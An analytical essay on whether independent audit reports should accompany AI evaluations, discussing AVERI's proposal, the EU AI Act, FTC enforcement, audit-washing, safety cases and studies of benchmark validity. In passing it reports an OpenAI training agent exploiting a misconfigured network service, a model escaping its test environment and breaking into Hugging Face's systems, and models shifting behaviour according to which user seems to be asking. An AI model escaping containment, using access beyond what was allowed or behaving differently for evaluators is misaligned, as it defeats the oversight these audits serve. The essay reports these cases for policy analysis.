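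The argument for written findings is that readers can't check whether a score supports a particular use. According to AVERI's proposal, public information rarely shows "whether conclusions drawn from evaluations meaningfully generalize", or whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. Publishing more would only partly help, because some details are legitimately confidential and others require expertise to interpret. A clinic can read that Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, but it can't tell from that score how well a chatbot built on Astra would answer its patients. A reviewer with access to the unpublished records could at least tell the clinic whether anyone had tested that.

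A finding with stated limits also gives people something definite to rely on or dispute. Each buyer now has to judge the evidence alone, and few have the staff to do it. With an audit report, hundreds of employers could start from the same finding about a CV tool. In its proposal, AVERI expects shared assessments to make it cheaper to check a product before buying it, and to help a buyer prove later that it took reasonable care. A vendor that disagreed with the finding could dispute a particular step in the reasoning. Careful vendors might also benefit, because without audits, a vendor that tested its tool on 200 older applicants and a rival that tested on none can make the same claim, and the rival has lower costs.

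These benefits depend on buyers reading the findings and acting on them, which the proposal largely assumes.

### From NTIA's recommendation to current proposals

NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) came close to describing the audit report. It said that every AI audit should, at a minimum, be able to evaluate claims about a system's "fitness for purpose, performance, processes, and controls". It also suggested considering "pre-release claim substantiation" for some high-risk systems, in sectors such as health care and finance, with periodic checks after release. Under such a rule, the chatbot company would have had to support the claims in its brochure with evidence before selling to clinics.

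NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed. It acknowledged that auditing all such systems might not yet be feasible because AI auditing was still immature, but it expected a requirement to speed up the field's growth. NTIA could only make recommendations, and no general federal requirement followed.

Most current proposals concern frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed, would have auditors verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. It focuses on developers because improving one model benefits every product built on it. High-risk settings would need additional, more specific assessments. Under AVERI's proposal, an audit of OpenAI would therefore not cover the clinic's chatbot, which someone else would have to examine.

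The proposal states that an audit of a company further down the chain would be fully credible only if the underlying model had been audited too. This requirement seems too strong for a claim like the CV vendor's. A test of the finished tool measures how often it agrees with recruiters, whatever model is inside. Auditing the model matters more for rare failures that a test on 1,000 applications would miss.

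Some advocates of a requirement would gain work from it. The proposal has 48 authors, who don't necessarily endorse all of it. They include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test models, and of the AI Underwriting Company. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assurance services, criticises a "giant loophole" in the White House accord.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a new body to provide accreditation and funding, arguing that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select. "Entirely" is an exaggeration, since the UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra, but readers of the system card see the institute's findings only in OpenAI's summary.

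People who agree that outsiders should assess AI may still disagree about how. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a vendor could use a vague certificate to deflect complaints about how its system treats older applicants. A report that listed the claim about those applicants as undecided would be harder to misuse.

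### A system card with an audit report

None of these proposals sets out a workflow for this exact report. The table combines the audit steps in AVERI's proposal with the way developers release models now.

| Stage | Now | With a required report |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The developer chooses the tests and any pass marks | The developer also lists the claims it expects to make, and the auditor reviews the plan |
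| Testing | The developer runs tests and invites some outsiders to run others | The auditor also checks the records and reruns a sample |
| Release decision | The developer decides | The developer decides after receiving the auditor's final findings |
| Publication | The developer publishes its card | The card includes a finding on each claim and the developer's replies |
| After release | The developer corrects the card | The auditor also reviews changes that could void a finding |

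The auditor has to start early. Even the lowest level of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* typically takes a few weeks, whereas Apollo had three days with Astra. If the auditor began only when the final model was ready, every release would wait for weeks. An auditor who joined at the planning stage could examine interim versions and spend the last days checking which results still applied to the final one.

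An early start also allows pre-registration, in which the parties write down the questions, metrics and success criteria before anyone sees the results. The proposal recommends this so that nobody can pick a favourable criterion afterwards. Rerunning a sample of the tests would catch other problems. An auditor who did this for Astra's health tests might have found the misconfiguration that OpenAI later corrected.

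The mildest rule would require developers to wait for the report before deciding whether to release a model, but would not require a favourable finding. If the auditor found that the evidence did not settle a claim, the developer could run more tests, narrow the claim, or release the model with the finding published alongside it, so that customers would know the claim was unsettled.

A stricter rule would take the decision to deploy away from the developer. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) argues that model cards and audits only describe systems, and proposes a binding certificate for each deployment. The system would get scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, externality (its effects on third parties), control and auditability, and each score would have to reach a threshold set for that jurisdiction and field. If every threshold were 70, a chatbot that scored 60 on control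 and 95 on the other four would fail.

Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so under this rule as written, a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily unless the evaluators reversed the scale. The certificate would also provide different information from the audit report. An employer reading the certificate would learn that it was allowed to use the CV tool, but not necessarily that the evidence on older applicants was inconclusive.

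Under the milder rule, the auditor's findings would appear next to the claims they concern. For example, OpenAI claims that Astra respects boundaries better than its predecessor. An auditor might find that the tests support this comparison but not a broader claim that Astra respects unstated boundaries, because it took malicious actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Today, a reader has to find OpenAI's claim and the institute's results in a long card and connect them.

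OpenAI makes no claim about use in Astra's health section, but the auditor could still record that no finding covered advice to patients, so the chatbot company would know not to rely on the score. A developer could also respond to the requirement by claiming less. Readers would lose little if the evidence didn't support the missing claims.

AVERI's proposal would let the developer see the draft findings, correct factual errors and supply further evidence, but not dictate the conclusions. The auditor would document the developer's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record with its own response. An arbitrator would handle disputes the parties couldn't resolve. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

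Readers could then find disagreements in one place. METR and Anthropic reached different estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but readers had to compare separate publications or read a commentator's blog to learn this.

Parts of this workflow already exist. METR has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage work, and AVERI's proposal counts that review among the first audits at its lowest level of assurance. METR examined the company's argument, as the proposed auditor would, but Anthropic had agreed to the review voluntarily.

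### A conformity assessment with an audit report

For the CV tool, the vendor now tests the product, writes the technical file, examines that file itself and signs the declaration of conformity. The audit report would come after the vendor writes the file and before it examines it. Annex IV has no heading for the report, but it would fit naturally next to the description of why the performance metrics are appropriate, with references to the signed test reports. The file has to be ready before the sale, so the auditor would have to finish by then too.

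Under internal control, the report would add a challenge to the vendor's claims, which the procedure now lacks. An auditor would question in writing whether agreement with one retailer's recruiters shows that the tool will suit any employer. The vendor would still be responsible for the product and sign the declaration. But if it signed despite an "unsupported" finding, there would be a record that a market surveillance authority could later demand. This might discourage careless claims even if the public never saw the report.

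The medical chatbot would probably go to a notified body, which could use the report to decide where to look. If the auditor had found the claim about recognising emergencies well supported, the body might check a sample of the records. It could demand further tests under its existing powers if the evidence on small children had been judged inconclusive. It couldn't simply adopt the auditor's verdict, because it has to decide whether the chatbot complies with the law, and a product can break a rule on record-keeping even when every claim made about it is well supported.

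Two outside reviews of the same evidence may also be wasteful. Where a notified body already takes part, lawmakers could instead have it list the provider's deployment claims in its decision, with a finding on each. The case for a separate auditor is stronger under internal control.

The report's limits would reach users through the instructions for use, which already have to cover expected accuracy and known limits. For the CV tool, the vendor could copy the wording almost directly from the report:

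> This tool was tested on applications for store jobs at one retailer in Ireland. The tests do not establish how well it agrees with recruiters on applicants over 55. The tool should be reassessed if you change your hiring criteria or if people over 55 make up more than a third of applicants.

Job applicants could read these limits in the EU's public database even if the full report stayed confidential. Patients could look up the chatbot's limits there only if it also fell under Annex III. Otherwise, the clinic would have to tell them.

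### A first trial in a regulatory sandbox

An outside tester's report has already become part of an official regulatory document in one European pilot. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. At the end of the testing, the authority issues an Exit Report, which can support later audits. Every EU member state must set up at least one sandbox by August 2027.

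A user of the software first fills in a questionnaire about the AI system's risks, users and sector. A language model turns the answers into an "AI System Card", a standard profile that the user consults when choosing tests from a catalogue. Buscemi and colleagues note that this profile is unrelated to the system cards developers publish. The software then converts results from different testing tools into one format and generates a report with sections for different readers.

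In the pilot, the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, which also develops the software, tested an Italian startup's chatbot for writing data-protection assessments. The chatbot was vulnerable to some malicious prompts. After the startup added safeguards, the chatbot resisted better in a later run, though the paper doesn't give the success rates. The report became an appendix to the official Exit Report.

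The pilot tested only part of the idea. It skipped the step that creates the AI System Card, so there is no evidence yet that the card leads to the right tests. The language model used in that step also occasionally gets the sector wrong, and the user has to correct it. The testers ran both tests outside the software's own test engine and imported the results, and the pilot produced no audit logs. Formal conformity assessment is a future goal that depends on standards the EU hasn't finished.

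Buscemi and colleagues also point out that a provider with influence over the choice of tests can make its system look good by leaving some out. Their software lists the chosen tests in the report so that the authority can see what is missing. The authority can also insist on a minimum set. But the software can't weigh the results, so someone would still have to decide which of the startup's claims the tests supported. In the pilot, technical, legal and domain experts interpreted the same results differently.

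### What a stated limit does in law

US advertising law already penalises companies whose claims go beyond their evidence. The Federal Trade Commission, the country's main consumer-protection agency, requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective advertising claim before publishing it (FTC, 1984). How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the product, the consequences if the claim is false and the cost of testing, so a health chatbot would need more evidence than a recipe chatbot. If an advertisement says how much evidence supports a claim, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that much.

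The FTC applied this rule to AI in its case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised over 98% accuracy across all types of text, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing accurately, while customers submitted marketing text. Its accuracy on non-academic text written by AI was around 53%. A customer who checked 100 AI-written blog posts might have expected the tool to miss about two, but it would have missed about 47.

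Workado settled, and the final order, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates to 28 August 2025, bars it from making claims about how well such tools work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The FTC explains that Workado must also keep that evidence. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. That requirement would have come closest to a published audit report, though without an independent author. The FTC's announcement of the final order doesn't list it.

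An auditor could have reported in a few lines that Workado's claim was possibly supported for academic text and unsupported for everything else. A company with such a finding in its files can hardly argue that it had a reasonable basis for the broader claim. If it advertises only the narrower claim, the same report is evidence in its favour. "Independently audited" would itself be a statement about the level of support, so the CV vendor would take a risk by printing it above a claim that the auditor had called unsupported.

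A favourable report wouldn't give a company immunity. Under the FTC's policy, approval by a self-regulatory group doesn't automatically protect a company, and the same presumably applies to approval by a private auditor. A limit disclosed deep in a long card wouldn't necessarily correct a misleading headline, because the FTC considers what an advertisement communicates as a whole. Evidence gathered after publication doesn't undo the original violation, which is another reason for the auditor to finish before release.

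The FTC's willingness to pursue AI cases has varied. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews, partly because it considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The administration had told the agency, in its AI Action Plan, to review all its final orders for such burdens, Inside Privacy reports. But the Rytr case was about what users could do with a product, not unsupported claims of accuracy. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring three firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegedly false claims about an AI marketing service.

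In the EU, a limit on use stated in a system's instructions would bind the user as well as the seller. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to follow the instructions for a high-risk system, so a hospital that used a tool assessed only for store jobs to select surgeons could be in breach. The vendor could not escape its own duties by stating the limit in the instructions while promising broader uses in its brochure, since both help define the system's intended purpose.

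### What would need a new law

| Change | What it would take |
|---|---|
| A developer has its claims audited and publishes the findings with its system card | A voluntary decision |
| A provider adds an audit report to its technical file | A voluntary decision |
| A hospital or government buys only audited systems | A contract term or purchasing policy |
| Auditors use the same format and the same rules for "supported" and "undecided" | A standard or official guidance |
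| Every provider of a high-risk system argues for each deployment claim in its technical file | An amendment to Annex IV |
| An outsider judges the claims for every system under internal control | New EU legislation |
| US developers must publish an audit report with each system card | A new state or federal law |

The voluntary changes could start now, for example with the auditors that the six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire. But companies that are less confident in their evidence are less likely to volunteer.

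Purchasing rules would put pressure on reluctant companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits before buying frontier AI, particularly for health and defence. It presents this as a middle way between doing nothing and a mandate for the whole industry, which might burden developers without making anyone safer. However, a developer that didn't sell to governments could ignore such a rule.

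A standard could make reports comparable, so that two auditors meant the same thing by "supported". It probably couldn't add an outsider to the internal control procedure, which the Act defines as one the provider carries out itself. But Article 11 lets the Commission amend Annex IV, which sets the contents of the technical file, to keep up with technical progress. The Commission might therefore be able to require claim-by-claim arguments without a new act of Parliament and Council, though providers would still write those arguments themselves.

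The Commission could bring in an outside assessor by using its power to extend assessment by notified bodies, but it or lawmakers would also have to ask for findings on claims.

In the United States, Illinois would need to change its law the least. It already requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, so legislators could add deployment claims to what the auditor checks and tie the audits to releases. California and New York would have to create an audit duty first. NTIA suggested delayed implementation as a way to require audits before there were enough auditors. Lawmakers could, for example, start with claims about health care and finance and set a later date for other sectors.

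## The cases against a requirement

Two groups oppose requiring an audit report. One would let developers judge their own evidence, as long as authorities can penalise them for misjudging it. The other distrusts developers but fears that an audit report would make weak evidence look strong.

### Leaving the judgment with the developer

The CV tool's vendor knows which versions failed, which data it discarded and why it chose the cut-off score. An auditor would have to learn all this from the vendor before adding anything useful. Developers can also test as often as they change a model. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with frequent improvements, while experts checked that the tests measured the right things.

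Insiders can also act faster. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. An auditor reviewing the evidence before the next release would have been too late to intervene.

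Opponents also worry that audits would blur responsibility, because a vendor whose tool fails could blame the auditor who approved the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* replies that audits complement internal safety work and regulation without replacing either. The vendor would still sign the declaration of conformity, though a favourable finding might make it harder to argue that the vendor had been careless.

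The cheapest alternative to requiring audit reports is a better reporting template. The claim about older applicants was undecided because the vendor had tested the tool on only 60 of them. A template that required the number of cases and the 95% interval for each age group would have shown this in one row of a table. The vendor could then spend the auditor's fee on testing 140 more older applicants, which would help employers more than an auditor's explanation that the sample was too small.

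But a template can't show whether the vendor filled it in honestly. If the vendor had dropped 60 unfavourable applications, every row could still look complete. A template can also require the wrong information. Under the Hiroshima AI reporting framework, AI developers answer a common set of questions. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes OpenAI's account of the testing done before GPT-4o's launch, which involved more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. Those figures describe the effort, but readers can learn little from them about which claims the tests supported.

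Some opponents do not want even a mandatory template. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model bills for US states, preferred voluntary codes and industry standards in a comment quoted in NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024). The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, part of the main US trade union federation, took the opposite view, telling NTIA that certification usually shows only that a developer followed guidelines written by itself or its industry.

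### The EU's reasons for simplifying

EU lawmakers' reasons for simplifying the AI Act would count against requiring audit reports on AI evaluations, though they did not vote on such a requirement in 2026. In the preamble to the amending regulation, they explain that late standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Keeping the original start date would have risked a significant rise in costs.

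Lawmakers also wanted to avoid unnecessary outside assessment. They wrote that a product containing high-risk AI shouldn't automatically have to go to a notified body if product law lets its maker rely on harmonised standards instead. They asked for new standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product law, so that companies, especially small ones, don't have to repeat tests and paperwork. An auditor who reran a sample of the vendor's tests would add the kind of work that lawmakers were trying to remove.

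These reasons concern cost, delay and duplication. Lawmakers didn't argue that providers judge their own test results well, though part of the problem will go away if the missing standards arrive. The same reasoning weakens the case for better templates. Lawmakers withdrew the Commission's power to impose a common template for providers' post-sale monitoring plans so that each provider could tailor its own. The Commission must publish a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

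Some critics of the Act think lawmakers should have done more to ease its requirements. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". Anyone who agrees would presumably consider a required audit report excessive too.

### Safety cases

With a safety case, the developer would still make the judgment but would have to write out its reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report in which the developer argues step by step, citing evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on such reports.

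A safety case for the medical chatbot might begin with the claim that it is safe enough to answer adults' messages in French and German while a nurse is on call. That claim could rest on two narrower ones, that the chatbot recognises at least 98% of emergencies and that it passes any message it can't interpret to the nurse. The company would need evidence for both, and a reason to think the evidence applies to this clinic's patients, which Toulmin calls a warrant. If nobody had tested the handover to the nurse, the gap would be obvious. A safety case has to include the warrant, but Annex IV of the AI Act only partly requires it.

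OpenAI began moving towards this approach after one of its models escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be difficult, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity.

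In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. An internal advisory group can check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders test the most capable models before release.

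Such a review would be a serious alternative to an audit if it were built around a safety case, because the people deciding would have an argument to assess. But it would leave the judgment to the developer, and the July breach shows that a developer can misjudge a system it knows well. OpenAI knew its network better than any outsider could, yet its models got past the controls it relied on. OpenAI has since concluded that isolation alone can't contain its strongest models. An auditor might have missed the flaw too.

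Safety cases and audits are compatible. Buhl and colleagues see a use for safety cases in government regulation as well as self-regulation, and an auditor could work faster from a written argument than from a folder of test reports. However, a safety case covers only safety, so an employer couldn't use it to find out whether the CV tool's assessments match those of its recruiters.

### Enforcement, and OpenAI's own position

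People who trust self-assessment usually rely on enforcement to keep developers honest. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. If the allegation is right, it undermines trust in developers' promises. But the watchdog noticed the missing documents without an audit, and a regulator could demand them without one. An audit adds more when a developer has published an assessment whose conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence.

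OpenAI doesn't hold the first objection. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" and asked for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessment. These would apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, so the vendor of a CV tool would be exempt. That answers part of the objection about cost, but the employer would still have to rely on the vendor's word.

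On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. A developer can evidently remain responsible for its model while letting outsiders examine it closely.

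OpenAI also wants a say in how outside assessors work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four priority areas and seven principles for its assessors. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw, but if assessors find that the evidence doesn't support a claim, customers could rely on that claim until the finding is published.

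### Audit-washing

The second group of opponents would find most of these arrangements too friendly to developers. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined the term "audit-washing" for using weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system's characteristics, performance or risks. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, they warn that a poor audit is "at best meaningless" and at worst excuses the harms it was supposed to reduce.

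HireVue, which sold hiring software to large employers, gave critics an early example. After complaints that its algorithms for assessing candidates in video interviews were biased, the company publicised an audit in January 2021. According to its press release, the audit found that the software's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". A job applicant reading that wouldn't know what HireVue had advertised, how the auditor defined fairness, or which groups of candidates the auditor had considered. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) asked whether such audits make algorithms less biased or are simply good publicity.

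Auditors also lack agreed criteria. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2023) found that AI audits remained poorly defined. It argues that without standards, a company's claim to have passed an audit is hard to verify and may make bias and harm worse.

In the earlier example, the chatbot recognised 985 of 1,000 emergencies, and the threshold was 98%. An auditor who looked only at that score would conclude that the chatbot met the threshold, while one who compared the whole 95% interval with the threshold would call the result undecided. Both could defend their method, so the company could hire the auditor whose method gave it a pass.

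A wrong verdict could do more damage than no verdict. Suppose the chatbot would miss 50 of every 1,000 emergencies at a clinic, and a nurse reading its replies would catch 45 of those. With only a test score, the clinic might keep the nurse and miss 5. If the clinic trusted an official-looking report and did without the nurse, it would miss all 50.

ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* calls current fairness audits "legitimation theater" that can create a false sense that a problem has been solved while pushing aside the people most affected. Better statistics wouldn't answer this criticism. For the CV tool, the vendor wrote the claims and an employer would read the findings. Rejected applicants might care more about whether they could appeal, which no finding addressed.

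Companies under audit might help decide what counts as a pass. The EU and the UK have already written audits into their laws on online platforms. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, technology companies and traditional auditors will develop the practice of auditing within that legal framework. The same could happen with audits of deployment claims.

### How advocates answer the charge

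Advocates of audits accept much of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and notes that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards to audit against. It proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. This body would set standards, withdraw accreditation from bad auditors and fine them for serious violations. It might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which could reveal whether the first had been lenient.

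No such body exists for AI yet, so the proposal addresses the charge only if lawmakers create one before audits become routine, or at least alongside them. NTIA was willing to require audits while methods were still developing, but wanted the scope of those audits to depend on the risk and on how mature the methods were.

The proposed audit report would also be harder to misuse than HireVue's press release, because "undecided" would be a normal result. But this helps only people who read the report, and a vendor could still advertise the audit and leave out the findings.

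Many critics don't oppose audits as such. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, credits outside investigations such as ProPublica's 2016 work on risk scores in criminal sentencing with spurring advocacy against AI harms. Mozilla told NTIA that audits can be more than audit-washing if the incentives are right and auditors have enough independence and access. *Outsider Oversight* surveys audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concludes that audits "alone" are unlikely to make those who deploy algorithms accountable. It recommends measures that let third parties take part effectively.

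### The alternatives to an audit

Public bodies, which don't depend on developers' fees, could do the testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that British and American government institutes found safety problems in models that developers then fixed before release. But these institutes concentrate on frontier models, while the AI Act will cover large numbers of hiring tools and other systems. The paper also expresses doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise and staff, or could adapt quickly enough.

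Liability would make companies pay for harm rather than have someone approve their evidence beforehand. The Cordell Institute, a US research centre on law and medicine, told NTIA that procedural tools such as audits fail without strong, enforceable consumer and civil rights. It called rules limited to transparency and bias reduction "AI half-measures". Liability is attractive when nobody agrees on how to judge tests, but it works only after someone has suffered harm and can prove it. An older applicant may never learn why the CV tool rejected them. An audit report could supply some of the missing proof, but a weak, favourable one could help the vendor's defence. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore opposes giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits.

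Under a licensing system, a company would need permission before deploying its product. Saparning's proposed certificate, which would set minimum scores for risk and control, would work this way. A licence has more force than an audit report, but the licensing authority would have to interpret the same tests. If the methods are too immature for an auditor to judge a claim, they are also too immature to justify a licence.

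Limits on deployment can avoid that problem. A rule that a nurse must read every reply would protect patients even if the chatbot's test scores meant nothing, though the clinic would lose much of the time it hoped to save. Some limits still depend on tests. In 2026, the European Union banned AI systems intended to create intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers other systems that could foreseeably do so, unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they are up to date and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, so someone must judge whether a provider's evidence shows this.

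### Four disputed questions

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much delay is acceptable to prevent a given harm. Much of it, though, depends on four questions of fact:

1. Can tests support claims about real use? Advocates expect that a reviewer can often show that a result holds for a stated group of users. If the tests are too weak for that, honest auditors will return "undecided" almost every time, and only careless ones will return anything else.
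2. Can auditors judge freely? They need to see the unfavourable records as well as the good ones, and to be able to publish a bad finding without losing their next contract.
3. Do reports change decisions? A report is worth its cost if a vendor withdraws a claim because of it, or a clinic keeps its nurse. It does harm if buyers see the word "audited" and stop asking questions.
4. Can audits keep pace at a bearable cost? *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A large developer might be able to pay for repeated reviews, but a small vendor might have to choose between updating its product and keeping its report valid.

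## Can test results support claims about real use?

A score can justify a decision about use only if every system with that score should get the same decision. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) states this condition formally for evidence in general.

Suppose two medical chatbots, A and B, each answer 920 of 1,000 exam questions correctly. In patients' messages, A recognises 99% of emergencies and B recognises 90%. A clinic that requires at least 98% should accept A and reject B. But if the clinic has only the exam scores, any rule based on them will accept both chatbots or reject both, and so will be wrong about one of them.

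In symbols, let E(s) be the evidence about a system s, and let D(s) be the right decision about it. The evidence settles the decision exactly when there is a rule φ for which

D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every system s

or, in the paper's notation, D = φ ∘ E. For the two chatbots, E(A) = E(B) = 920, so φ has to give the same answer for both. But D(A) is "accept" and D(B) is "reject", so no such rule exists. Mansouri and Arai call a group of cases with the same evidence "mixed" if its members need different decisions.

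Further analysis of the same scores therefore can't help, because the 95% interval around 920 out of 1,000 is the same for A as for B. The clinic needs either a new measurement, such as a test on patients' messages, or a well-founded assumption that rules out chatbots like B. That assumption would serve as Toulmin's warrant. In one of the paper's simulations, the evidence alone was enough to decide 16.1% of cases. Adding a true assumption, an equation that linked the measured quantity to an unmeasured one, raised this to 97.0%. A false equation would presumably have produced many confident mistakes.

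### Results from simulations and chemistry

Mansouri and Arai also simulated what happens when someone applies a test's uncertainty estimate to an outcome the test didn't measure. They used a standard method to draw intervals that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The intervals contained the measured outcome 94.98% of the time, but contained the unmeasured outcome, on which the deployment decision depended, only 10.07% of the time. When they adjusted the intervals using data on the unmeasured outcome, coverage rose to 94.42%. Where the two outcomes differed most, even knowing the measured outcome exactly settled only 45.4% of decisions.

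The paper's real data came from Tox21, a public collection of toxicity tests on chemical compounds. The paper treated seven of the tests as the evidence and the result of another test as the decision. Of the groups of compounds with identical results on all seven, 97.9% contained compounds with different results on the other test.

That figure overstates the problem, because a group of 1,000 compounds counts as mixed even if only one differs from the rest. When Mansouri and Arai decided each group by majority, they were wrong about only 1.19% of new compounds. The strict condition is therefore too demanding for an auditor judging a claim about a rate. The error rate that the evidence still allows is more useful, and it varies widely. In JARVIS, a database of materials, majority decisions were wrong in 20.3% of cases. Measuring the missing property wherever the evidence was unclear reduced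 this to 0.128%. The extra measurements were worth making if each cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision. For Tox21, the limit was about a hundredth.

These data are synthetic or come mostly from chemistry and materials science, apart from a small check on image classifiers. They show that an excellent score can fail to settle a decision, but not how often this happens with language models. Evidence on that comes from tests of the models themselves.

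### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that usually answer easy questions correctly do so reliably. They wrote 544 prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into families of four close variants. On single tries, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Given four tries, all five could solve every family, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than an inability to do the tasks.

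A clinic could misread a chatbot's 97% score in two ways. It could overlook how many errors the score allows, which is about six a day if the chatbot answers 200 messages. It could also assume that the errors always concern the same kind of message, such as questions about children's doses, and plan to send those messages to a nurse. That plan won't work if the chatbot answers a question correctly in the morning and gets a rewording of it wrong in the afternoon.

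The size of the drop doesn't transfer directly to a medical chatbot. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had already failed, so the benchmark probably exaggerates how often models fail on easy tasks in general. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. All the tasks were single exchanges, whereas a patient may send a dozen messages. But a vendor could cheaply repeat the calculation on its own cases by running each one several times with small changes in wording. Tests of this kind can support a claim about consistency.

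### Who the model thinks is asking

Models can also respond differently depending on who seems to be using them. Some coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, pass the user's email address to the model. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used this to present Claude models with 280 user identities while keeping the tasks the same. A quarter were well-known people in AI, and another quarter were ordinary Americans. The rest were celebrities from other fields and invented people with the same employers as the AI figures.

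With the well-known AI people, Claude reported slightly less confidence that it would act as it had just said it would (1.4 percentage points lower) and that it could solve hard problems (1.5 points lower). The shifts were larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5.0 points, and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often than for ordinary users. For the linguist Emily Bender, it treated them as suspicious 14 points more often than for ordinary users.

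The effect also appears in models other than Claude. Of 24 models from several developers, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. But in a full rerun on another model, GLM-5.2, different people produced the largest shifts, so an auditor can't rely on checking a few famous names.

Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have revealed much, since Claude mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of trials in the main experiment. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers and head of the nonprofit laboratory Transluce: "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

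Zhong and colleagues point out that many alignment tests use invented names and companies, so they may miss behaviour that only a real identity triggers. If an auditor logs in under a well-known name, the model might also respond in a way that no clinic would see. How much this matters depends on the claim. The study measured reported confidence, grading and the handling of borderline requests, but it didn't test whether answers to patients become less accurate. If accuracy shifted by one percentage point, a tool that scored 92% against a minimum of 85% would still pass, but a chatbot that scored 98.5% against a minimum of 98% might not. An auditor could check for such a shift by running part of the test through the clinic's own accounts.

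### What a model states and what it does

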